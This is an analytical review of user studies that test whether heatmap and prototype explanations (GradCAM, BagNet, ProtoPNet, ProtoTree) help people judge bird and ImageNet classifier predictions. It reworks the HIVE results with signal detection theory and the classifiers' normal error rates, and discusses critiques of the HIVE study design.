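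GradCAM's lead over the other methods should also be treated with caution, because participants could compare the strength of several heatmaps. In the agreement task, where they couldn't, GradCAM had one of the lowest accuracies on birds. ProtoPNet participants had no such cue in the distinction task, because Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores and weights from its display. They seem to have judged by resemblance, but were still wrong nearly half the time. They rated similarity to the prototypes at an average of 2.9 out of 4 for the species they chose and 2.1 for the species they rejected.

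For ProtoTree, participants instead decided whether each of two prototypes was present in the photograph, and only one of the four combinations led to the right species. Their accuracy was 33.8%. If they were equally good at both decisions, and the decisions were independent, they got each one right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Half of the photographs in the heatmap studies were ones the classifier got wrong, so these percentages don't show how accurate someone using it would be. At the GradCAM bird classifier's normal accuracy of 81%, participants would have chosen correctly about 63% of the time (0.81 × 71.2% plus 0.19 × 26.4%). As in the agreement task, always accepting the top prediction would do better, at 81%, although here the screen didn't mark which prediction was the top one.

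### Asking which class the model chose

The output-prediction task uses the same four heatmaps, but the right answer is the class that the model chose, even if that class is wrong. It tests whether people can identify the model's decision from the explanations, so a participant could score perfectly without knowing the bird's species.

| Images | Method | Classifier was right | Classifier was wrong |
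|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| CUB | BagNet | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 46.8% | 34.0% |

When the classifier is right, the correct class and the model's choice are the same option, so scores on the two questions are close (71.2% and 69.2% for GradCAM on birds). The cases where the classifier is wrong are more informative because the two answers differ. In those cases, participants using GradCAM on birds identified the model's choice 53.6% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing, but identified the correct species only 26.4% of the time. This suggests that the heatmaps helped participants identify the model's prediction but gave them little help in judging whether it was correct.

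The task should have been easy with BagNet, because the model always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest average, so participants only had to find the heatmap with the most red and the least blue. They picked the right class about half the time when the classifier was correct, and 30.0% of the time on birds when it was wrong, which is not clearly better than guessing. Kim and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar, and may not suit tasks that require telling classes apart.

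The task is hard with BagNet partly because the heatmaps of two classes can have similar averages. If the classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.25, their scores differ by ln(0.60/0.25), or about 0.88, which for BagNet is also the difference between the averages of their heatmaps. Squares within one heatmap may differ by far more. To find the predicted class, participants would have to add up the colours over each heatmap by eye and notice a small difference between the totals. People do this less exactly than a computer. The task presumably gets harder when the classifier errs, because its leading scores are often closer together.

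This result shows that people can struggle to use an explanation even when it is faithful to the model. A BagNet heatmap records exactly how the model reached a score, and the rule for turning four heatmaps into a prediction takes one sentence to explain, but participants still couldn't apply the rule reliably. Printing each heatmap's average beside it would have solved the problem completely, though then nobody would need the heatmaps to find the model's choice.

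A researcher who runs both tasks should publish how often participants chose each option, not only how often they were right. The accuracy figures for GradCAM's mistakes on birds, for example, are compatible with two interpretations. If all participants named the same class in both answers, 80% of their choices went to either the predicted or the true species and only 20% to the other two, which would mean the heatmaps had helped them narrow down the options. If they usually gave two different answers, the correct species may have received 26.4% simply because people were guessing.

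Kim and colleagues contrast their version with an approach that first teaches people to predict the model. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers methods for explaining large vision models, for example, participants studied five training images, then predicted the classifier's output on seven new ones. The researchers screened participants with a practice session and a quiz, and added a test question that anyone paying attention should get right. *VisionLogic* (2025), which presents a method for finding the visual concepts a classifier relies on, describes longer training. Participants had sessions of 5, 10 and 15 images, with explanations and the model's decisions, before a test on seven new images without explanations.

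In these studies, participants answer without seeing an explanation, so they can succeed only if the earlier explanations taught them something general about the model, such as that it identifies a fish by the angler's fingers. HIVE's participants could see the explanations while answering and only had to read them correctly. An explanation could do well on one test and badly on the other, so a result on either should not be treated as a measure of how well people can predict the model in general. HIVE's test is closer to the birdwatcher's situation, since the birdwatcher gets an explanation with every prediction.

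### Telling participants what the photograph shows

ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, so a participant may not know which one the correct class refers to. A photograph of a desk with a typewriter and a lamp on it could be classed as any of the three. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the ImageNet studies with the same images but told participants each photograph's true class. The four candidate heatmaps were still unlabeled, so participants knew they were looking for the typewriter heatmap, for example, but not which one it was.

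| Task | Method | Classifier was right, without → with label | Classifier was wrong, without → with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | GradCAM | 51.2% → 49.2% | 30.0% → 27.2% |
| Distinction | BagNet | 38.4% → 34.8% | 26.0% → 27.2% |
| Output prediction | GradCAM | 48.0% → 48.0% | 35.6% → 33.2% |
| Output prediction | BagNet | 46.8% → 42.8% | 34.0% → 32.8% |

Although the label gave participants more information, accuracy fell slightly in six of the eight comparisons, stayed the same in one and rose in one. Kim and colleagues suggest that the label may lead participants to prefer the heatmap that covers the named object most neatly. That would be a poor way to choose, because the heatmaps for wrong classes often cover the object just as well.

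The explanation is plausible, but the changes may be due to chance. With 50 participants in each group and such large differences between individuals, the standard error of each comparison is roughly 4 to 6 percentage points, and every change is smaller than its standard error. It is safer to conclude that the label made no detectable difference. This is still informative, since the label should have clearly improved performance if participants had been failing mainly because they didn't know which object to look for.

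### Matching a heatmap to one of two objects

A more recent study, *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026), instead showed people one heatmap at a time and asked which object it was for. It used vision-language models, which measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. Researchers can use such a model to produce a heatmap for any word, even one that names nothing in the picture. The heatmap for "sheep" may highlight a dog or a horse, because the model represents the three words in similar ways. The researchers developed a correction, Orthogonal Semantic Projection, which removes the part of a word's representation that it shares with related words. They then tested whether the correction made heatmaps easier for people to read.

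The study used 50 photographs that each contained at least two different objects. For each photograph, it applied five heatmap methods, with and without the correction, to each of three words, which produced 1,500 heatmaps. The 200 participants each saw 31 heatmaps, including a very clear one as an attention check, which 98% passed. Participants did not know which word had produced each heatmap. They were asked "Based on the heatmap, which class is the model focusing on?" and chose one object in the photograph, another object in it, or "none of them". They rated their confidence, then learned the answer and rated how well the heatmap had helped them understand it.

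The correction improved accuracy, confidence and the ratings of the heatmaps. In an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would explain, the correction had a clear effect on accuracy (*F*(1, 1950) = 149.8, *p* < 0.001). The heatmap method also had an effect (*F*(4, 1950) = 87.1, *p* < 0.001).

This question is closer to output prediction than to distinction, because the right answer is the word the heatmap was generated for, regardless of whether any prediction is correct. It is also much easier than HIVE's question. A participant who sees colour on the dog and none on the horse can answer "dog" at once, because the objects are familiar, have names and stand in different places. When the choice is between two species of sparrow, both labels refer to the same small bird, so the location of the colour can't separate them in this way. A method could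 therefore do very well in the two-object study without helping a birdwatcher choose between the species.

HIVE lacks the "none of them" option, which lets participants reject a heatmap that marks neither object. That option appears to have been the right answer when the word named something absent from the photograph. A researcher could add it to a distinction task in which the true class is sometimes missing.

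The improvement may, however, be smaller in ordinary use. For the user study, Bilgiç and colleagues gave the correction a list of only three words for each photograph: two objects that were present and one that was absent. The correction could therefore remove from the "dog" heatmap what "dog" shared with "horse", the alternative that participants had to rule out. Someone who doesn't yet know what is in a photograph couldn't choose the words so well. The researchers also found improvements in automatic tests with longer, more general lists, but those tests measured how well heatmaps matched outlines of the objects and did not involve people.

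## What the two tasks show about the same explanations

Kim and colleagues tested GradCAM heatmaps from the same bird classifier in both tasks, with opposite results. In the distinction task, GradCAM had the highest accuracy of the four methods on birds the classifier had identified correctly, at 71.2%, compared with 54.5% for ProtoPNet. In the agreement task, participants who saw a GradCAM heatmap could barely tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Their sensitivity (d′) was 0.15, compared with 0.53 for ProtoPNet. Someone choosing an explanation method for a birdwatching app might therefore pick GradCAM after running only the distinction task, but would probably rule it out after running only the agreement task.

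### Why the results reverse

In the distinction task, the reddest heatmap usually belongs to the class the model chose, so participants who pick it will usually be right when the classifier is right and wrong when it is wrong. This would account for their accuracy with GradCAM, which was 71.2% on correctly classified birds and 26.4% on misclassified ones. The strategy is useless in the agreement task because participants see only one heatmap, always at full strength.

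This explanation is an inference, since the published accuracies don't show how participants made their choices, but other work on GradCAM makes it plausible. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, trained a different network on the CUB birds and drew GradCAM heatmaps for the two species it gave the highest probabilities. They chose photographs at random from those where the second species had a probability above 0.1. By eye, the two heatmaps looked much alike and differed mostly in intensity.

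Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured how closely the heatmaps for a classifier's top class and runner-up resembled each other on ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. They took the 5% of pixels that each heatmap highlighted most, calculated how many the two had in common, and tested whether the typical overlap was below half. For GradCAM on ResNet50, the kind of network that Kim and colleagues used, they found no sign that it was (*p* = 1). On DenseNet, the overlap was clearly below half, but this result did not hold when they took the heatmap from a different layer. With ResNet50, then, the hottest region is often little help in telling which of the two leading classes a heatmap belongs to, and the strength of the colour is the more obvious difference.

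But participants must have followed the colour less often, or less successfully, when the classifier was wrong. If 62% of them had always picked the heatmap of the model's choice and the rest had guessed, their average on correctly classified photographs would have been 71%, as in HIVE. On misclassified photographs, where only the guessers could be right, it would have been about 10%. The actual average on misclassified photographs was 26.4%.

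There is some evidence for this. When Kim and colleagues asked which species the model had chosen, accuracy with GradCAM fell from 69.2% on correctly classified birds to 53.6% on misclassified ones. But even if participants had given the same answer to both questions, an even split of the remaining 46.4% of choices would have given the other three species about 15.5% each. The true species received more than that. Some participants may have given two different answers because they saw two questions and assumed the answers should sometimes differ.

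Participants might instead have picked the heatmap that covered the bird best, which would produce the same reversal. In the pointing game, the true species' heatmap scores higher than the runner-up's when the classifier is right, but lower than the predicted species' when it is wrong. The main evidence against this account is that Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between such scores and participants' choices.

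Scaling each heatmap separately would help decide between the two accounts, but swapping their colour strengths, so that the runner-up's heatmap is the reddest, would be a stronger test. Participants who follow the colour should then choose the runner-up even when the classifier is right.

The researcher could run two further checks without new participants. The first is to write a program that always picks the heatmap with the highest average and see whether people make the same choices on the same photographs. The second is to compare individuals. If some people follow the colour and others don't, those who do best on photographs the classifier got right should do worst on the ones it got wrong.

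### Putting both tasks on one scale

Accuracies of 71.2% with four options and 52.6% with two are hard to compare directly. Signal detection theory allows a rough comparison, because d′ can be calculated for tasks with several options.

Each of the *M* options gives the participant some degree of conviction, and the participant picks the option with the most. For a wrong option, the conviction comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. For the correct option, it comes from a distribution of the same shape with a mean of d′. The probability of a correct choice is then:

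$$P = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\,\Phi(x)^{M-1}\,dx$$

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. The term φ(*x* − d′) describes how likely the correct option is to produce conviction *x*, and Φ(*x*) raised to the power *M* − 1 is the chance that every wrong option falls below *x*. With four options, a researcher has to solve the equation numerically or look up d′ in a table. *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice* (Hacker and Ratcliff, 1979) lists a d′ of 1.53 for 71% accuracy and 1.57 for 72%, so GradCAM's 71.2% corresponds to a d′ of about 1.54.

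The table below converts the other results in the same way. It leaves out ProtoTree because participants in that study made two yes-or-no decisions instead of comparing four explanations. The fourth column reverses the conversion and gives the accuracy that the agreement task's d′ would predict in a choice among four explanations.

| Images | Method | d′, agreement | Four-way accuracy this predicts | d′, distinction, classifier right | d′, distinction, classifier wrong |
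|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 0.15 | 29% | 1.54 | 0.05 |
| CUB | BagNet | 0.50 | 39% | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 0.53 | 40% | 0.98 | not tested |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 0.42 | 37% | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| ImageNet | BagNet | 0.04 | 26% | 0.47 | 0.04 |

GradCAM on birds stands out, with a d′ of 1.54 in the distinction task and 0.15 in the agreement task. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because with 50 participants the plausible ranges, about 1.2 to 1.9 and −0.1 to 0.4, don't overlap.

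The other methods show a smaller gap in the same direction, including ProtoPNet, whose participants could not use colour strength as a cue. Part of the gap probably comes from the wrong answers in each task. In the distinction task, when the classifier is right, the wrong options are runners-up that it ranked lower. In the agreement task, the wrong predictions come from other photographs, where the classifier ranked a wrong answer first. The explanation for such a prediction shows the evidence that led to it, so it is likely to be more convincing than a runner-up's. The distinction task is therefore easier in this respect, even for people who are equally good at telling birds apart.

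The formula also relies on several assumptions that HIVE's data probably violate:

- All the wrong options are equally convincing. In fact the second-ranked species should usually look more plausible than the fourth.
- The options are independent. The four heatmaps show the same bird, and because the researchers scaled them together, a very strong heatmap makes the others look weaker.
- Participants have no favourite position. If some people tend to click the first heatmap, putting the options in random order stops this from favouring the right answer, but their accuracy still suffers and d′ comes out too low. *Auditory Sketches*, a study of how well people recognise simplified sounds, deals with a similar problem by estimating people's preference for each of four answers along with d′.
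- Everyone is about equally sensitive. If 62% of participants followed the colour and the rest guessed, a d′ of 1.54 would describe none of them.

These problems make the second decimal place meaningless and could shift any single value by a fair amount. The contrast between GradCAM's results on correctly and incorrectly classified birds remains, since it is just as clear in the raw accuracies.

### What a participant's verdict is worth

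A birdwatcher deciding whether to accept a prediction cares less about d′ than about how likely the prediction is to be right. That likelihood depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the user's judgement. Half of the predictions in the agreement task were wrong, so the results need adjusting to the classifier's error rate in normal use.

According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the bird classifier behind the GradCAM heatmaps was right on 81.0% of test images. Of 1,000 predictions, it would get 810 right and 190 wrong. If users accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, as HIVE's participants did, the result would be:

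| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 586 | 128 | 714 | 82% |
| User rejects | 224 | 62 | 286 | 78% |

Overall, 81% of the classifier's predictions are correct. Among the predictions that users accept after seeing the heatmap, 82% are correct, compared with 78% of those they reject. Knowing whether a user accepted a prediction therefore barely helps to tell whether it is correct.

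As with ProtoPNet, users would do worse by following these verdicts (about 65% right) than by accepting everything (81%). Even a rejected prediction is more likely to be right than wrong, so a user who wants the most correct verdicts should accept it after all. The same is true of the six agreement studies in HIVE's main results, which exclude the versions with example images and the second ProtoTree study:

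| Images | Method | Accepted predictions that are right | Rejected predictions that are right | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts if users accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | GradCAM | 82% | 78% | 65% | 81% |
| CUB | BagNet | 79% | 62% | 67% | 74% |
| CUB | ProtoPNet | 84% | 70% | 68% | 80% |
| CUB | ProtoTree | 82% | 80% | 61% | 82% |
| ImageNet | GradCAM | 80% | 67% | 65% | 76% |
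| ImageNet | BagNet | 67% | 66% | 56% | 67% |

People's verdicts are more informative with ProtoPNet than with GradCAM, because the predictions they accept are 14 percentage points more likely to be correct than those they reject, compared with 4 points for GradCAM. BagNet does slightly better on birds, with a gap of 17 points, partly because its classifier makes more mistakes. These figures assume that people would accept and reject predictions at the same rates when errors are rarer, which HIVE did not test.

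Counting correct verdicts gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. A birdwatcher who rejects a correct prediction loses a little information by writing down "unidentified sparrow", while one who accepts a wrong prediction might add a false record to a conservation survey. If accepting a wrong prediction is *k* times as bad as rejecting a correct one, accepting a prediction is worthwhile only if the odds that it is right are better than *k* to 1.

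For GradCAM, these odds are about 4.6 to 1 for predictions that participants accepted and 3.6 to 1 for those they rejected. The user should accept every prediction if *k* is below 3.6 and reject every prediction if it is above 4.6, in which case they can ask an expert or leave the bird unidentified. Participants' judgements are worth following only when *k* is in the narrow range between the two. For ProtoPNet, the range is wider, from about 2.3 to 5.4, so its explanations would be useful in more situations, though still only where a wrong acceptance is at least twice as bad as a wrong rejection.

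Which explanation is better can also depend on the consequences of each kind of mistake. The *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asked people whether an AI's prediction was correct and compared several forms of explanation. With SHAP, a method that assigns each part of an input a share of the model's output, participants recognised the most correct predictions but the fewest incorrect ones. It might suit someone identifying garden birds for fun but be a poor choice for the conservation survey. The model's confidence scores, which are simpler than any heatmap, helped participants most.

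### Whether the distinction task reduces confirmation bias

Kim and colleagues say that the distinction task reduces the effect of confirmation bias. They are right about the measurement, because a tendency to say yes doesn't favour any of the four options.

However, participants are still just as inclined to say yes. Having chosen among four heatmaps will not stop them from accepting a prediction if they later open an app that shows one species name with one heatmap. A good score in the distinction task is therefore no evidence that people will resist a wrong prediction shown alone. To test whether comparing explanations has a lasting effect, a researcher could have one group do the distinction task before the agreement task and another do only the agreement task. A less negative criterion, *c*, in the first group would suggest that the practice had made people more cautious.

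But the app could show more than one prediction. If it always displayed the top few species, users would compare explanations in real life as they do in the distinction task. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *PCNN*, using bird photographs from CUB. All participants saw a photograph and the classifier's top prediction, and answered yes or no to whether the prediction was correct. One group of 33 people also saw five example photographs of the predicted species. Another group of 27 saw one example from each of the classifier's top five species.

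| Examples shown | Correct predictions accepted | Incorrect predictions accepted | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 0.58 | −1.05 |
| One from each of the top five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 0.82 | −0.43 |

People who saw several species rejected about half of the wrong predictions, compared with 22% for people who saw one species. Their overall accuracy was higher, at 64.58% compared with 54.55%. The values of d′ (sensitivity) and *c* (bias), calculated here from the published rates, suggest that most of this gain came from people being more willing to reject predictions. They were only modestly better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Without a bias toward accepting predictions, the group that saw one species would have scored about 61%.

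Greater doubt helps when half of the predictions are wrong, as they were in this study. But the model that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues used was right 88.59% of the time in ordinary testing. At that rate, the group that saw several species would catch about 31 more errors in every 1,000 predictions but would reject about 99 more correct ones. The share of correct verdicts would fall from 83% to 76%. The display with several species would then be better only if accepting a wrong prediction does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

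So the reply has some support, since seeing the alternatives made people less willing to accept a wrong answer. But participants could only accept or reject the top prediction, not choose one of the other four species. An interface that let them choose could turn some of the rejections into correct identifications.

### "Why this class?" and "why this one and not that one?"

GradCAM's heatmaps may also suit the distinction task badly because each one marks the regions that raise the score of a single class, while someone choosing between two species needs a comparison of the two. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of explanation pointwise and says it answers questions like "Why Husky?" A contrastive explanation compares two classes, as in "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?"

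Suppose the streaked brown back of a sparrow adds 5 points to the score for clay-coloured sparrow and 5 to the score for Brewer's sparrow. A pale stripe on the crown adds 1 point to the first score and nothing to the second. Both heatmaps will mark the back most strongly, although it has no effect on which species scores higher. The stripe determines that, but it appears only faintly on one heatmap and not at all on the other. A participant who sees the two heatmaps side by side has to subtract one from the other by eye.

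A computer can do the subtraction instead. Eriksson and colleagues tested a method from 2022 that starts with the heatmap for the target class *t* and subtracts a weighted mixture of the heatmaps for all the others:

$$\text{contrast}^t = \text{heatmap}^t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s\,\text{heatmap}^s, \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(y_s)}{\sum_{k \neq t}\exp(y_k)}$$

Here *y* is a class's score, and each weight α is that class's share of the probability not assigned to the target class. If the target, clay-coloured sparrow, has a probability of 0.60 and Brewer's sparrow has 0.25, the weight for Brewer's is 0.25/0.40, or about 0.63. The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest weight. The method leaves out GradCAM's last step, which sets negative totals to zero, so that the result can show evidence against a class as well as for it.

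When two species share most of the probability, their contrastive heatmaps are nearly opposites, with the regions that favour one counting against the other. To check whether these regions affected the classifier's choice, Eriksson and colleagues blurred everything except the regions that favoured the runner-up and ran the photograph through the network again. The runner-up's share of the top two species' combined probability rose from 0.29 to 0.46 when they used ordinary GradCAM to pick the regions, and to 0.76 when they used the contrastive version.

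The method in *CASE* uses a similar idea. It finds the three classes that the classifier most often confuses with the target and removes the part of the calculation that the target shares with them. Williamson and colleagues found that the resulting heatmaps for the top two classes overlapped by less than half on all four networks they tested, including ResNet50. The highlighted regions also mattered to the classifier about as much as GradCAM's did. On ResNet50, hiding either method's regions lowered the classifier's confidence by 0.14.

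Both tests used the classifier rather than people, so they don't show that contrastive heatmaps would help a birdwatcher. Someone who sees the crown marked still needs to know which species has the pale stripe. The choice of rival also matters. Elisha and colleagues point out that fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but does not explain why the animal is a dog rather than a cat. Without a caption, a heatmap doesn't show which classes are being compared. If the true species is not among the rivals, the heatmap may contrast two wrong answers.

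When the classifier is wrong, a contrastive heatmap shows more clearly what led it to choose the wrong species. This might help participants identify the model's choice without helping them identify the true species. Researchers evaluating contrastive heatmaps should therefore ask participants to identify both, and separately analyze the photographs the classifier got wrong.

### Choosing a task

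Task names don't reliably show what a study measured. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a "human distinction task" that follows HIVE's format, with explanations for four classes, but asks which class the model predicted. Kim and colleagues would call this output prediction. In *PCNN*, "distinction task" means accepting or rejecting a single prediction, which is much closer to HIVE's agreement task. *InfoDisent* (2024), which presents another prototype-based method, describes two studies. One measured people's confidence in a single prediction. In the other, people saw explanations for the top two classes and were asked which one the model had chosen. Accuracies aren't comparable across these tasks because the number of options differs.

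It is safer to choose the task that fits the question. For an app that shows one prediction at a time, the agreement task is a closer match than the distinction task.

| Question | Task | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Will people accept wrong predictions when they see one at a time? | Agreement | Acceptance rates for correct and incorrect predictions, d′ and *c* |
| Should a user act on their own verdict or accept everything? | Agreement | The share of accepted and rejected predictions that are right at the classifier's normal accuracy, and the relative cost of each mistake |
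| Can people find the right class among several candidates? | Distinction | Accuracy when the classifier is right and when it is wrong, and how often people chose each option |
| Can people tell which class the model chose? | Output prediction | Accuracy on photographs the classifier got wrong, where the model's choice and the true class differ |
| Do people use what a heatmap marks, or only how strong it looks? | Distinction, with heatmaps scaled together for one group and separately for another | The difference in accuracy between the groups |
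| Does showing several candidates make people better judges or only more doubtful? | Agreement, with one candidate on screen for one group and several for another | The change in d′ and the change in *c* |

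## Adapting the tasks to prototype explanations

A heatmap fits on the screen in either task, but a full prototype explanation does not, so researchers testing ProtoPNet or ProtoTree have to leave part of it out. Each omission affects what the results mean, and other researchers have objected to some of the choices Kim and colleagues made.

### What HIVE removed

A person would have to read 2,000 comparisons, ten for each of 200 species, to follow ProtoPNet's whole calculation. Even the explanation for one species is long, with ten rows that each contain the prototype, the training photograph it came from, a heatmap of the matching region, a similarity score and a weight. That makes 50 items for one species and 200 for the four species in a distinction task.

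After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues reduced this to the matches between prototypes and regions of the photograph, which they considered the most important part of the model's reasoning. The supplementary material for *HIVE* lists the changes:

- Participants saw prototypes for one species in the agreement task and four in the distinction task, instead of all 200.
- The researchers removed the heatmaps, similarity scores and weights, along with the total score for each species.
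- They shuffled the prototypes, which ProtoPNet normally lists from most to least similar.
- They deleted 331 of the model's 2,000 prototypes, which left about eight per species.

The researchers removed the scores and shuffled the order so that participants would judge similarity for themselves. Someone who sees a match at the top of the list with a high score beside it will probably call it a good match. Even with these changes, the ProtoPNet sessions lasted 13.6 minutes on average, about twice as long as the GradCAM sessions.

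ProtoTree's tree has 511 decision nodes. A photograph passes through at most ten of them, but the pilot studies suggested that even ten were too many for participants. In the distinction task, participants therefore saw the model's decisions at all but the last two nodes on the path and made those two themselves. The researchers removed the similarity scores here too, and changed the path from horizontal to vertical so that participants could scroll down it in the order the model follows.

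This made the task much shorter, but it also meant that the tree had already narrowed 200 species down to four, always including the right one, before participants began. The results therefore can't show whether people would notice if the tree made a mistake at an early fork, such as the third.

Participants unfamiliar with decision trees might also have struggled with ProtoTree, so Kim and colleagues first taught participants using a small tree that sorted fruit into five classes with three decisions. Participants followed a worked example and did two exercises, each followed by the right answer and the reason for it. They got 86.5% of the exercises right, so most of them evidently understood how a tree works, but their accuracy on the birds was close to chance. The difficult part was probably deciding whether a patch of one bird was "present" in a photograph of another. The fruit exercises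 tested this skill only with familiar objects.

### Whether people and models agree on what looks similar

HIVE's participants rated each match between a prototype and the photograph from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar), which directly tests whether people see the resemblance the model detected. Kim and colleagues then compared these ratings with the model's similarity scores.

For ProtoTree, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's judgments was 0.06, so the two shared less than half of one percent of their variation (the square of the correlation). The model's similarity score for two patches was practically no help in predicting whether a person would find them similar.

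ProtoPNet's scores aren't comparable between photographs, so Kim and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which depends only on the order of the values. The correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task (*p* = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (*p* = 0.12). Neither is significantly negative, so the researchers conclude that there is a gap between the model's judgment and people's.

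This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The wording implies that a negative correlation would have meant agreement, which makes sense if the researchers numbered the model's best match 1 and its worst match 10. The *p*-values are also consistent with a calculation that used only ten data points, perhaps one for each position in that ranking. With ten points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.52 runs from about −0.87 to +0.16. If this reading is right, people may have agreed with ProtoPNet fairly well in the agreement task, but the study was too small to show it. The ProtoTree result is better evidence of a gap between people's judgments and the model's.

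Participants did use their own ratings consistently. In the ProtoTree agreement task, they rated the prototypes 2.4 on average when they accepted the prediction and 2.0 when they rejected it, and the difference was larger for ProtoPNet. The supplementary material for *HIVE* interprets this as a sign that participants understood how the models reason. They seem to have applied roughly the same rule as ProtoPNet, choosing the species whose prototypes looked most like the photograph. But a person and a model can apply the same rule and reach different answers if they differ on which patches look alike.

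### Objections to HIVE's approach

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) argue in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that HIVE is a poor test of prototype methods. They point out that it covered only two such methods on one set of images, and raise several objections to its design.

People don't agree on what the points of a rating scale mean. One participant's "somewhat similar" may be another's "somewhat not similar". This matters most when comparing participants' ratings with the model's scores, because inconsistent use of the scale would weaken any correlation. It matters much less for HIVE's accuracy figures, which depend only on whether participants accepted or rejected a prediction, or on which species they picked.

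They also object that HIVE hid the activation values, which show how strongly each prototype matched. A ProtoPNet user would normally see these numbers, so HIVE tested a reduced version of the explanation. But Kim and colleagues had a good reason to hide them in the distinction task, besides wanting independent ratings. The classifier had got every photograph in that study right, so the species with the highest total was always the correct answer. Participants who saw the totals could have scored 100% by choosing the highest one.

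That reason doesn't apply to the agreement task, which shows only one species. A low total might help people notice that the prediction is wrong. A researcher could get both measurements by asking for the similarity ratings first, then revealing the scores and asking whether the prediction is correct.

The third objection is that HIVE grouped the prototypes by species, whereas many of these models weigh all their prototypes together. This is a more serious problem for some models than for others. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to one species, and its original display also adds up the evidence one species at a time, so the grouping loses fairly little. ProtoPool, a later method, lets several classes share a prototype, so sorting its prototypes into separate groups would misrepresent how it works.

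Davoodi and colleagues also criticise the rectangles that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw around a matching region, which HIVE kept. In one of their examples, the model responded to scattered patches of background around the animal, and the smallest rectangle containing all of them also contained part of the animal. A participant would naturally compare the two animals, although the model had compared the backgrounds. This is probably the most damaging objection, because some of the disagreement between people and the model about similarity may come from the rectangles.

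Finally, Davoodi and colleagues object that HIVE asked people about bird species without evidence that they could tell 200 species apart. This objection misses the purpose of the test, which was to measure whether explanations help the people who need them because they can't identify the birds themselves. Davoodi and colleagues instead wanted to know whether people can understand the explanation at all.

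### Three alternative tests

The researchers divided that question into three parts and tested each on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used seven methods and three sets of images: the CUB birds, a set of car models, and seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves from ImageNet. Six of the methods were prototype classifiers. The seventh, ACE, was a baseline that finds recurring image parts but doesn't classify images. The researchers outlined the area where activation exceeded 70% instead of drawing rectangles. Participants had to answer all seven practice questions correctly before starting.

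The first test measured whether a prototype makes sense by itself. Participants saw prototypes from two methods and chose the better one. In a second version, they could also answer "both" or "none", which shows how often people found a prototype acceptable rather than just better than the other.

The second test used the same format to test similarity. Each option paired a prototype with the region of a new photograph that it had matched, and participants chose the pair whose regions were closer in concept. The researchers picked the prototypes that mattered most to the model's decision, since less important ones might not appear in the photograph.

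In the third test, participants saw the ten prototypes that had responded most strongly to a photograph, in order of strength. Each had a species number and a confidence level, with the strongest match set to 100% and the others scaled to it. Participants then guessed which species the model had predicted.

| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match judged similar | Model's prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
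| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |

High scores in the first column are easy to overrate because they mainly show that the prototype falls on the animal and not on the background. The instructions asked participants to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying that the image shows a bird because of that part. A patch of a sparrow's head passes this test easily, even if many other species have a similar head. The test is close to a human version of the pointing game.

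The similarity results are more revealing because the standard was just as lenient. The instructions gave a face and a paw as an example of two regions that don't match, so people should usually have accepted a match between two heads. They still found fewer than half of the matches similar for every method, and ProtoPNet was only about ten percentage points ahead of the baseline. This supports HIVE's claim of a gap between human and model judgments of similarity, without relying on rating scales or rectangles. The findings aren't quite the same, however, because HIVE asked whether people and the model rank matches in the same order, which they could do even if most of the matches looked poor.

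Davoodi and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gap. They found that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet groups with just one prototype per group, although the matches looked very unlike the prototypes. A classification is correct as long as the photograph is closer to the right prototype than to the wrong ones, and nothing in the training requires the match to convince a person. For example, if a photograph of a wolf is at a distance of 8 from the wolf prototype and 9 from the fox prototype, the model correctly classifies it as a wolf, even though neither prototype looks much like the animal.

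Participants didn't need to compare any images to achieve ProtoPNet's 96.0% in the last column, which looks very different from any result in HIVE. If six of the ten prototypes have the number 12 and high confidence levels, the model probably chose species 12, and the instructions told participants to look at the species numbers. The test also left out every photograph for which using only the ten strongest prototypes would have changed the model's decision. The result shows that people can follow the final step of the calculation when it is short and they can see the numbers.

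That is still useful for finding models whose final step is hard to follow. ProtoPool scored only 48.8%, partly because its prototypes belong to several classes at once. On the CUB birds, its ten strongest prototypes led to the same decision as the full set only 12% of the time, so an explanation short enough to read would usually leave out something important.

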